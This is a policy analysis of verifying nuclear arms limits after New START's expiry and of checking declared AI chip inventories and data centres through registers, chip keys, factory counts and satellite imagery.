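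New START's expiry also removed a legal protection for satellite monitoring. The treaty had carried forward the 1972 promise not to interfere with national technical means, and it was the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. If Russia now put a net over a silo, as the Soviets did in 1977, the United States would have no such treaty to cite.

### What became harder to know

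| Question about Russia's forces | Without cooperation | What New START had added |
|---|---|---|
| How many silos are there? | A reliable count | Which silos held missiles |
| How many missile submarines and bombers? | A good count over time, from ports and air bases | Which tubes held missiles, and each bomber's number and home base |
| How many mobile launchers? | A partial count | The total, each launcher's base, and notice of moves between bases |
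| How many missiles are in storage? | Very little | Number, location and serial numbers |
| How many warheads are on a missile? | Very little | A declared number that inspectors could check |
| What could a new missile carry? | Radar tracks and any readable telemetry | Recordings of a few tests a year |

The State Department's January 2025 report to Congress supports the upper half of this table. Nearly five years after inspections stopped, and almost two years after the data exchanges stopped, the department stated "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) takes this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations without Russian help.

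They are probably right about launchers. But "large-scale" leaves out smaller violations, especially those involving warheads. If Russia added one warhead to each of 100 missiles that had room for it, the number of silos, submarines and trucks would stay the same, and satellite images would show only the vehicles used for the work. Morić and Korda concede that a country could pass such work off as maintenance, although an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious.

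American analysts in 2025 could also still use the earlier exchanges. They had received twelve years of declarations, and Russian notices had kept the list current until February 2023. An analyst who knows that a base had nine launchers in 2023 can look for a tenth. The list was three years out of date by the time the treaty expired, and it gets less useful as Russia builds, moves and retires missiles.

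Outside researchers can still publish estimates. The Federation of American Scientists put deployed warheads at 1,718 for Russia and 1,770 for the United States. Neither figure proves a violation of the limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons were available for it. The estimates look precise because they describe forces that both countries had declared for years. For Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty made it declare, published estimates run from 1,000 to 2,000. Estimates of its strategic warheads could become similarly vague if the exchanges don't resume.

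According to Morić and Korda, each side could add hundreds of warheads to existing missiles and might double its deployed total within a few years. Planners who cannot tell whether the other side has started adding warheads may assume that it has.

### What anyone can now buy

Satellite monitoring is no longer only for governments. The sharpest commercial cameras have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which means each pixel covers a square of ground that wide. This is about one foot, the lower end of what Milburn and Watman thought the best American spy satellites could achieve in 1979. Two large suppliers, Maxar and Airbus, sharpen their images with software and claim the result is equivalent to 15 centimetres. Another company, Albedo, received an American licence in 2021 to sell images with a resolution of about 10 centimetres.

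Government satellites still take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In August 2019 President Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch. Amateur analysts used its shadows and viewing angle to trace it to an American KH-11 spy satellite. The picture showed a resolution of 10 centimetres or better.

A lot of useful monitoring needs much less detail than this. An analyst can detect an open silo door at a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres, and silo-loading vehicles at 2.5 to 4.5 metres. Small markers are harder to detect. A nuclear-capable B-52 has a fin on each side of its fuselage that a conventional B-52 lacks, but each fin is only about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in a good commercial image.

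The best demonstration of what commercial imagery can reveal came in 2021, when it was used to study China, which had declared nothing. Within about two months, several non-government research teams announced that they had found hundreds of new silos in the country's north. The first announcement, at the end of June, described more than 100 silos in the western desert. Korda and a colleague reported a second field in late July, and an analyst at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, reported another likely site in August.

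The analysts knew what to look for because silos are an old technology and look much the same everywhere. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, so digging one produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. A hundred would produce 110,000 cubic metres, in open country, with construction vehicles all around. Morić and Korda acknowledge that American intelligence may well have found the Chinese fields earlier.

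But the photographs could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, or how many warheads each missile would carry. An agreed database would at least have given the observers a figure from China to check.

The interval between usable images of a site (the revisit time) can also matter as much as their resolution. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that crews need about twelve hours to load an SS-18 into its silo. If a satellite passes once every 24 hours and the crews start at a random time, it has a 50 percent chance of passing during the work. If it passes every four hours, it will pass about three times during the work.

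However, anyone can predict a satellite's orbit, so the crews can time their work to fit the longest gap between images. If that gap is thirteen hours, a crew that knows the schedule can always finish unseen, even if the average gap is only four hours. Ordinary cameras also need daylight, and a midwinter night at the Russian silo fields lasts about sixteen hours.

Radar satellites can fill that gap because they form images from the echoes of their own microwave pulses. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites had the resolution and frequency needed to detect missile loading. But that operation takes half a day at a known place, while a mobile launcher can leave its garage in minutes, and no existing constellation covers every base continuously.

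A government that finds a violation in a commercial image can also publish the image without revealing what its own equipment can collect, because anyone could have bought it. The risk of revealing this kept the Americans quiet about telemetry. The other side might still question the source, since many suppliers are American or European.

### Opening a silo for a satellite

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement without inspectors. Both countries would keep New START's limits, resume the data exchanges and notices, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also use what Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means", such as opening a silo or marking a launcher so that the other side can check it from orbit. These measures resemble START I's open displays but would also cover silos, submarine tubes and the warheads themselves.

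Suppose Russia has declared that a certain silo is empty. The United States names the silo and a time window when one of its satellites will pass overhead. Russia opens the hatch for that window. The satellite photographs the shaft, and analysts check whether it is empty, as declared. Each side would get a limited number of these checks a year. They could in theory come as a surprise, though Morić and Korda expect the host would need some flexibility.

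A satellite must be high in the sky to see into an open silo. If the opening is four metres wide and the tip of the missile is four metres below the rim, a camera more than about 27 degrees from the vertical cannot see the tip. Resolution also matters, because a missile two metres across would be about seven pixels wide in a 30-centimetre image and twenty in a 10-centimetre one. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of open submarine hatches with five bumps inside, which could be missile canisters or just watertight seals. They think cameras with a resolution of about 10 centimetres could probably tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good weather.

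The host could make this easier by lighting the shaft, painting the missile's nose cover a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in an empty silo. These aids would help an honest host more than they would help catch a dishonest one, because a dishonest host could put the reflector on a platform above a missile.

The picture shows the silo's status only at the moment it was taken. Crews could load the silo the next day, so the check depends on other satellites to detect the cranes and trucks.

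### What the software would do

Frequent imaging of every base would produce more pictures than people could study closely, so Morić and Korda propose having software sort them first. At an air base, radar satellites would take pictures day and night. An algorithm would find the aircraft, classify them by type, count them and detect which had moved since the last pass. They illustrate this with radar images of aircraft and helicopters at Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

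When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical camera to the bombers, which would have codes painted on their wings or fuselages. Analysts would look up each code in a shared database to see whether the aircraft was where it should be. A letter probably needs to be at least five pixels tall to be legible, which is 1.5 metres at a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel.

Mobile launchers could also have codes. The owner would display them at the base and could cover or remove them when the launchers went on patrol, so they didn't help an attacker. Satellites could then make some of the checks that only inspectors could make with serial numbers. The codes would have the same weakness, because Russia could paint one code on two launchers.

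Software can also detect traces that a person would miss. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which changes if the ground shifts by even a small fraction of a wavelength. An algorithm can compare two passes to reveal fresh vehicle tracks, even if neither pass captured the vehicle. Analysts used this method on fields near a Russian military base at Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine. For warhead storage sites, Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, so that any truck would leave a mark that the next satellite pass could detect.

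A mark on the road shows that something drove past, but not what it was carrying. Even a good algorithm would raise some false alarms. If it examined 10,000 images a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the two governments would have ten false alarms to explain each year. They would need somewhere to do so, and the proposal includes a standing commission like the one under New START.

### Decoys and the warhead problem

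A country with more missiles than it is allowed might make a loaded silo look empty by covering the missile with a false floor, which a satellite could not see beneath. Morić and Korda admit that confidence would depend on how sophisticated such tricks are expected to be. Their main answer is that deception gets harder as it grows. One false floor is easy to build, but a hundred would need workshops, deliveries and crews, and would have to go undetected during checks at times the other side chose.

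The same answer works less well for warheads. Under the proposal, crews would take the front section off a selected missile, remove its cover and leave the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, in the open for a satellite to count. Counting them would require the best cameras, because a cone half a metre wide would be five pixels across at a resolution of 10 centimetres and fewer than two at 30.

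The satellite could not distinguish real warheads from dummies. When the host declared an object non-nuclear, New START inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm it. Morić and Korda reply that the count would still set an upper limit, since a missile showing four cones has at most four warheads. The photograph establishes that limit only for the moment it was taken. Inspectors used to keep the front section in view while crews moved it, but a satellite passes overhead in minutes.

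Morić and Korda would keep the choice of missile secret until it is too late for the host to change the number of warheads. That may be difficult, because the host needs time to take the front section off and uncover it. The crew may also be able to remove a warhead or two in that time, then put them back after the satellite has gone.

Another proposal is to avoid counting warheads by assigning a fixed number to every missile of a type, much as SALT II counted whole types as MIRVed. That number is hard to choose. A country might have 400 missiles that carry one warhead each but could carry three. If each missile counts as three, the country uses up 1,200 of its 1,550-warhead limit, though 800 of those warheads do not exist. If each counts as one, it could add 800 warheads without changing its declared total.

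Morić and Korda's claim that their measures could provide the same transparency as New START's is hard to accept. The measures could come close for silos, bombers and submarines, but they would provide less transparency for warheads and would depend mostly on restored declarations for missiles in storage. Morić and Korda's more modest claim, that satellites would detect a build-up large enough to matter strategically, is much easier to defend.

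They also point out that inspectors rarely uncovered violations, and that a refusal to answer questions was a better sign of cheating. This somewhat understates the value of inspections, since a country that expects visitors has a reason not to cheat at the places they visit. But under New START, Russia had an hour to lock down a base after the Americans announced an inspection, and American inspectors saw that this was often long enough to move mobile launchers out.

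### Would either government agree?

The proposal avoids the access that Russia refuses to give, but it would still work only if both governments wanted limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to it. The article adds that budget cuts have left American arms control and intelligence agencies less able to carry out a new agreement.

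The American government had a case for letting the treaty end. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", citing China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told the network that "We did lose something". The two positions are compatible, because a treaty that leaves out China can still provide useful information about Russia. The United States now receives agreed data from neither country.

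In February, Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi agreed that talks should start quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When reporters asked about an informal deal to keep the limits for six months, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal. His answer weakens Morić and Korda's suggestion that an informal arrangement might be easier to reach.

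Six months later there was still no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making further offers, a source told Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

A state could also start alone, without waiting for a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposed "demonstrative verification", in which a country shows that it is keeping its commitments. Russia, for example, could open some silos during a satellite pass. But it would choose which ones, as it chose which missile tests to share under New START, and the United States would learn little about the silos it left shut.

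On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

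## How could declared AI chip inventories be checked?

No international agreement requires a country to declare its AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States and China are discussing other AI issues. At their September 2026 summit they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

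President Trump does not seem to want much more. He told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. A chip register would need similar reporting rules, because private companies own many of the chips.

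The Chip Security Act, a proposed US export law, comes closer to an inventory. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 2026) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the department up to a year to act and accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one method among several.

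The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association and the American company that designs most AI chips, privately told a congressman that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

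A law like this covers only American chips in other countries. A treaty would also have to cover the chips that stay in the United States and those that China makes for itself.

### What would the register list?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a chip register. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, each government would register its chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, identifiers where available, and how they are connected. The connections matter because chips wired together can train models that the same number of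 separate chips cannot.

A declaration modelled on START I would look much the same, with a few additions.

| Entry | Missiles under START I | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number | For each base | For each data centre, warehouse and repair shop |
| Identifier | Serial number, on mobile missiles | Serial number and, on newer chips, a cryptographic key |
| Owner | Always the state | The company or agency that owns the chip, and whoever operates it |
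| Date of the data | Updated every six months | Updated every three months or sooner |
| Notices | Movement, elimination, accident | Sale, movement, failure, destruction |

The register needs a separate line for the owner because chips, unlike missiles, often belong to one party and are used by another. For example, a company in Malaysia may own chips that a Chinese company rents over the internet. The register could therefore list the correct location of every chip without showing who is using it.

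Chip failures are a bigger problem than missile failures were, because an operator could report 500 working chips as broken and sell them. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggested that inspectors could watch the destruction, or that owners could store old chips until they were obsolete.

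If 5 percent of a million chips failed or changed hands in a year, operators would have to report 50,000 events, or about 137 a day, compared with about five notices a day in New START's first year. Operators could report chips in batches, and computers could do most of the matching, but honest mistakes would probably be far more common than they were with missiles.

### A printed number and a secret key

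An Nvidia data-centre chip comes on a module with a serial number, which software on the server can also read. The serial number is as easy to copy as the production number on a missile canister, and a dishonest operator can change what the software reports.

With a cryptographic key, the manufacturer puts a secret number inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number. The chip combines this with its secret number to produce a reply, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that the reply came from a chip with that secret number. The secret number never leaves the chip, and a cheat can't reuse a recorded reply because each check uses a new random number.

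Unlike a tag on a missile canister, the key is part of the chip it identifies, and the inspector can check it from another country.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already checks that a chip is running approved internal software, using certificates that Nvidia issues, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can confirm a chip's authenticity only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A register that used this software would have to rely on serial numbers for older chips, much as START I relied on canister numbers for missiles built before the treaty was signed.

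Relying on the keys means trusting the manufacturer that certifies them, which could put the same secret in two chips or certify chips that it left out of its production records. American officials would worry about this with Chinese chips, as Chinese officials would with Nvidia's. A determined government might also extract a secret from a chip it owned. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have weaknesses that would let owners get around remote monitoring. Drawing on earlier research, they estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a capable state.

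### How far away is the chip?

A key shows which chip replied but not where it is. To check the location, an inspector can time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond between question and answer. If a computer in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, or 750 if somebody used a faster radio link. The nearest large part of China, Hainan island, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there.

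An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Even if the owner doesn't interfere, the chip will seem farther away than it is, because cables take detours and both the routers and the chip add delay. A chip 500 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to reply, which would prove only that it was within 1,000 kilometres.

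These checks therefore work well for determining whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what American export officials want to know, but much less well for distinguishing a declared data centre from an undeclared one 30 kilometres away. That distance adds only 0.3 milliseconds, which is too little to detect if the chip's own computing time varies by half a millisecond. An inspector could put the timing computer in the same building as the chips, but somebody would then have to visit and guard it.

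A treaty between the United States and China would mostly need this second kind of check. Each country would declare chips on its own territory, and the other would want to know whether they were at the listed sites. American inspectors would also need timing computers they could trust inside China.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. But TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not explained how it will verify locations during American audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. One of the largest AI data centres holds about that many.

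A chip that does not reply is harder to interpret. It may be broken, switched off, in a military data centre with no outside connection, or in a smuggler's warehouse. When Nvidia first offered its monitoring software, customers could decline it. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

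### Counting at the factory

Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos and submarines and compare the totals with the declaration. They cannot count AI chips, because a module fits in one hand and thousands can sit in an ordinary warehouse. The independent count has to come from somewhere else, and the best place to make it is where the chips are manufactured.

Very few places make AI chips. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that perhaps two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Missile treaties placed monitors at a few factory gates to support satellite monitoring, whereas monitors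 at chip plants would provide the main count.

Monitors would do better to count chips at the final test, when each working chip can get its own number and key, than to count only wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. Some chips on a wafer don't work, and companies closely guard the share that do. Suppose a plant's wafers have room for 1,250,000 chips and the company says that 80 percent work, which makes 1,000,000. If the true share is 82 percent, there are 25,000 more working chips than declared, and monitors who counted only wafers might never notice.

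Inspectors could also compare declared chip numbers with deliveries of memory. Each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a million chips need 80 million gigabytes. If memory companies had delivered 84 million, the surplus would be enough for another 50,000 chips, and someone would have to account for it. Baker also proposes that monitors record purchases of chip-making materials, put instruments on the machines and watch the factory gates. To hide production, a manufacturer would have to falsify several sets of records consistently.

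American officials could ask Nvidia for its sales records, while Chinese officials would have to trust an American company or have their own monitors. China also has a growing chip industry, whose output the Americans would find harder to count. The most important chip plants are in Taiwan, which China claims and which is unlikely to join any such treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the UN's nuclear agency inspect its reactors without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

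### Fifteen thousand missing chips

With a production count, inspectors can check whether the total adds up, which they could never do with missiles in storage. Here is an invented example for one type of chip.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| Declared at listed sites | 940,000 |
| Documented as scrapped or exported | 45,000 |
| Unexplained | 15,000 |

The gap is 1.5 percent of production. It might come from chips in transit, unreported disposals, typing errors, thefts or a secret data centre, and the total alone does not show which. The factory error described above would be larger than the whole gap.

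Identifiers help a great deal here because inspectors can find out which 15,000 chips are missing and the last known owner of each. Suppose 9,000 of them were last recorded at 450 different companies, about 20 at each, and the other 6,000 all went to one dealer that has since closed. The first group looks like poor bookkeeping, so the inspectors would start by investigating the dealer.

They should also doubt the 940,000. An owner could sell chips secretly and leave them on the list. Baker gives a formula for how many entries inspectors need to check if they choose at random. If N is the number on the list, M the number of false entries and p the chance of finding at least one, they must check

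log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

chips. With 5,000 false entries among 940,000 and a 90 percent chance of finding one, the answer is about 432. The result depends on the share of false entries, so a list ten times as long with ten times as many false entries would need the same 432 checks. Chips are far more numerous than missiles, but this makes them no harder to sample.

Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and give little warning. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the American bill need not be random, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. Random checks of listed chips also would not reveal the 15,000 that are not on the list.

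Whether 15,000 chips is a lot depends on how much training the rule allows. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the unit researchers use to measure training. They calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed, would need two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, 15,000 H100s, about 940 times as many, would need 19 hours, or 11 weeks for a run a hundred times larger. Both runs would take somewhat longer in practice, because it is hard to keep so many chips working together efficiently.

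Under this draft, a register that was 98.5 percent complete could omit enough chips for someone to break the main limit every day. The same gap could be acceptable under a treaty that restricted only training runs on several hundred thousand chips.

### Smuggled chips and old chips

Smuggling evidence suggests that real gaps could be larger. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported in June. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The real number was probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts, but even half of 80,000 would be well over 15,000.

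Other figures are harder to use. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who wrote a bill on chip smuggling, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, but linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company counted every chip it deployed. The $4.6 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, and the gap between it and the $13.4 million mostly reflects how little outsiders can measure.

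Smuggled chips would also cause a diplomatic problem. To make an honest declaration, China would have to list chips that the United States says it should never have had, along with the companies that hold them, so it might prefer to leave them out. The treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, which American politicians would be reluctant to vote for.

Sales records could account for many of the chips made before factory counting began, but those records often end at a dealer. A stored chip deteriorates much more slowly than a hidden missile, though it usually loses its importance within a few years because new chips are so much faster. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better chips, so the more successful it was, the longer a hidden stock of old chips would stay useful.

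Private ownership also helps inspectors somewhat, because a chip passes through dealers, shippers, customs officers and repair companies, each with its own records and employees. The bill that Rounds wrote, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report illegal exports between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. Soviet missile crews were offered no such reward, and it would be less effective in a country where the government itself was hiding the chips and could punish informants.

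### Three proposals compared

In his 2023 study, Baker examined whether methods from nuclear treaties could work for chips, but he did not recommend the system he described. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues went further and considered how to check what large groups of chips are doing. Scher and colleagues put similar ideas into a treaty text and added strict limits.

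| | Baker | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments declare | Every advanced AI chip, and the machines that make them | Large-scale uses of chips, with the models, data and code involved | Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s |
| Who receives it | An international organisation | The states doing the checking, by methods that protect secrets | A technical body under a council that starts with the United States and China |
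| Main checks | Factory monitoring and random inspections | Six separate methods, from features in the chips to whistleblowers | Moving chips into declared sites with continuous monitoring |
| If something does not match | Inspections of suspicious places | A refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation | Inspections; chips that nobody can verify stay switched off |

Baker tentatively judged his system highly reliable, because a government hiding many chips would have to get past at least five kinds of check. This is reasonable if the checks are independent, but a government that controls the factory, the customs service and the data centre could defeat several at once. He also found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. He counts the INF Treaty's system among these, although American monitoring under that treaty missed the SS-23 missiles in Eastern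 Europe.

In their 2025 study, Baker and colleagues treat a chip count as only one part of the answer. An inspector could find every chip in its proper rack and still miss a forbidden training run. They divide the problem into checking that declared uses are what the owner says, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known chips or in hidden data centres. The six methods are meant to back one another up, so that a weakness in the chips' own security, for example, would not make the whole system fail. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have had little testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work.

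Scher and colleagues respond to the same weakness by proposing to gather the chips together, so that inspectors who cannot trust a chip from a distance can check it in person. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. If inspectors were unsure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Like the type rules for missiles, this resolves doubt against the owner. The plan would burden private companies far more than START I ever did, and neither government has shown any interest in it.

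The draft's threshold of 16 H100s also leaves a gap in the accounts. Smaller groups of chips may stay outside the declared sites as long as nobody connects them, and the draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to track their sale. The 15,000 missing chips could therefore be held legally, in a thousand groups of 15 at university laboratories and small companies, or they could be wired together in one building. The paperwork would be the same in both cases unless somebody found the building.

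## What could satellites check at declared AI data centres?

Satellites can easily spot a building that runs several hundred thousand AI chips, though they cannot count the chips. One of the largest sites needs more electricity than the city of San Diego, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the owner has to remove. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

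### What an image shows

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centres, explains in its *Methodology* how its analysts recognise them from above. They look for cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, and for rows of backup generators. They also look for a substation, which connects the site to the grid and in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

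Images are most useful while a site is being built. Crews clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and substations. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres wide, are sharp enough to date when the land was cleared and the roofs were added. Before the roof goes on, a sharper image may also show how the floor is laid out for server racks.

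The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with announcements by Khazna, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the frame was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

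A clearer case was in Memphis, Tennessee, where permits allowed the AI company xAI 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Analysts could count the turbines and compare the total with the permitted number, much as they did with missile silos.

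It is harder to tell whether a finished data centre is running. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured smears on the cooling fans, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Turning blades leave these smears because a satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments. Heat-sensing satellites may do better, because the chips run constantly and the building may stay in a narrow temperature range all day, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. The company SatVu launched a heat-sensing satellite with 3.5-metre resolution in March 2026.

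### From fans to megawatts

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling, because the cooling must remove the heat the computers give off. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts.

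A permit for the same building gave the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts.

The analysts then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the capacity available to the computers and their network. To estimate the whole site's power, including cooling, they usually multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

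Some estimates are less accurate than the one for Omaha. In theory, the real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice, where Epoch AI had only a rougher figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference figures, so it might be less accurate at an unfamiliar site. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

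The model can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* in early November, with 1,037 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, that estimate draws on regulatory filings and other reporting as well as satellite images. A more secretive government might not publish such filings.

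All these figures are for capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a site's peak power does not show how much computing it did in a given month.

### From megawatts to chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of IT power. A later version of its database gives 1,246 megawatts. To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, an analyst also has to know how much power each chip needs.

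According to NVIDIA, a server with eight H100 chips draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, which brings the total to about 1.454 kilowatts per chip. Dividing 946,000 kilowatts by 1.454 gives about 651,000 H100s.

But Colossus 2 has newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a filing that SpaceX, the parent company, made for its share sale. The filing lists at least 440,000 GB200 and GB300 processors, whose servers draw about 830 megawatts. With the same 14 percent added, each processor needs 2.15 kilowatts. The table also includes the mix of Huawei chips at Horinger. The last column converts each total into the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second.

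| If the chips were | IT power per chip | Chips in 946 MW | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 651,000 | 651,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 1.51 kW | 625,000 | 451,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 2.15 kW | 440,000 | 1,112,000 |

The option with the fewest chips has the most computing power. If an analyst doesn't know the chip type, 946 megawatts could correspond to between 451,000 and 1,112,000 H100 equivalents. If the power estimate may also be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the range widens to between 322,000 and 1,557,000, with the highest figure nearly five times the lowest.

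This uncertainty had a large effect on the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were there. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 H100 equivalents to 53,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

A declaration would narrow the range a lot. If the owner of Colossus 2 declared only the chip type, the range would be 794,000 to 1,557,000. If it also declared the power, and a trusted meter confirmed that figure to within 5 percent, the range would shrink to between 1,056,000 and 1,168,000.

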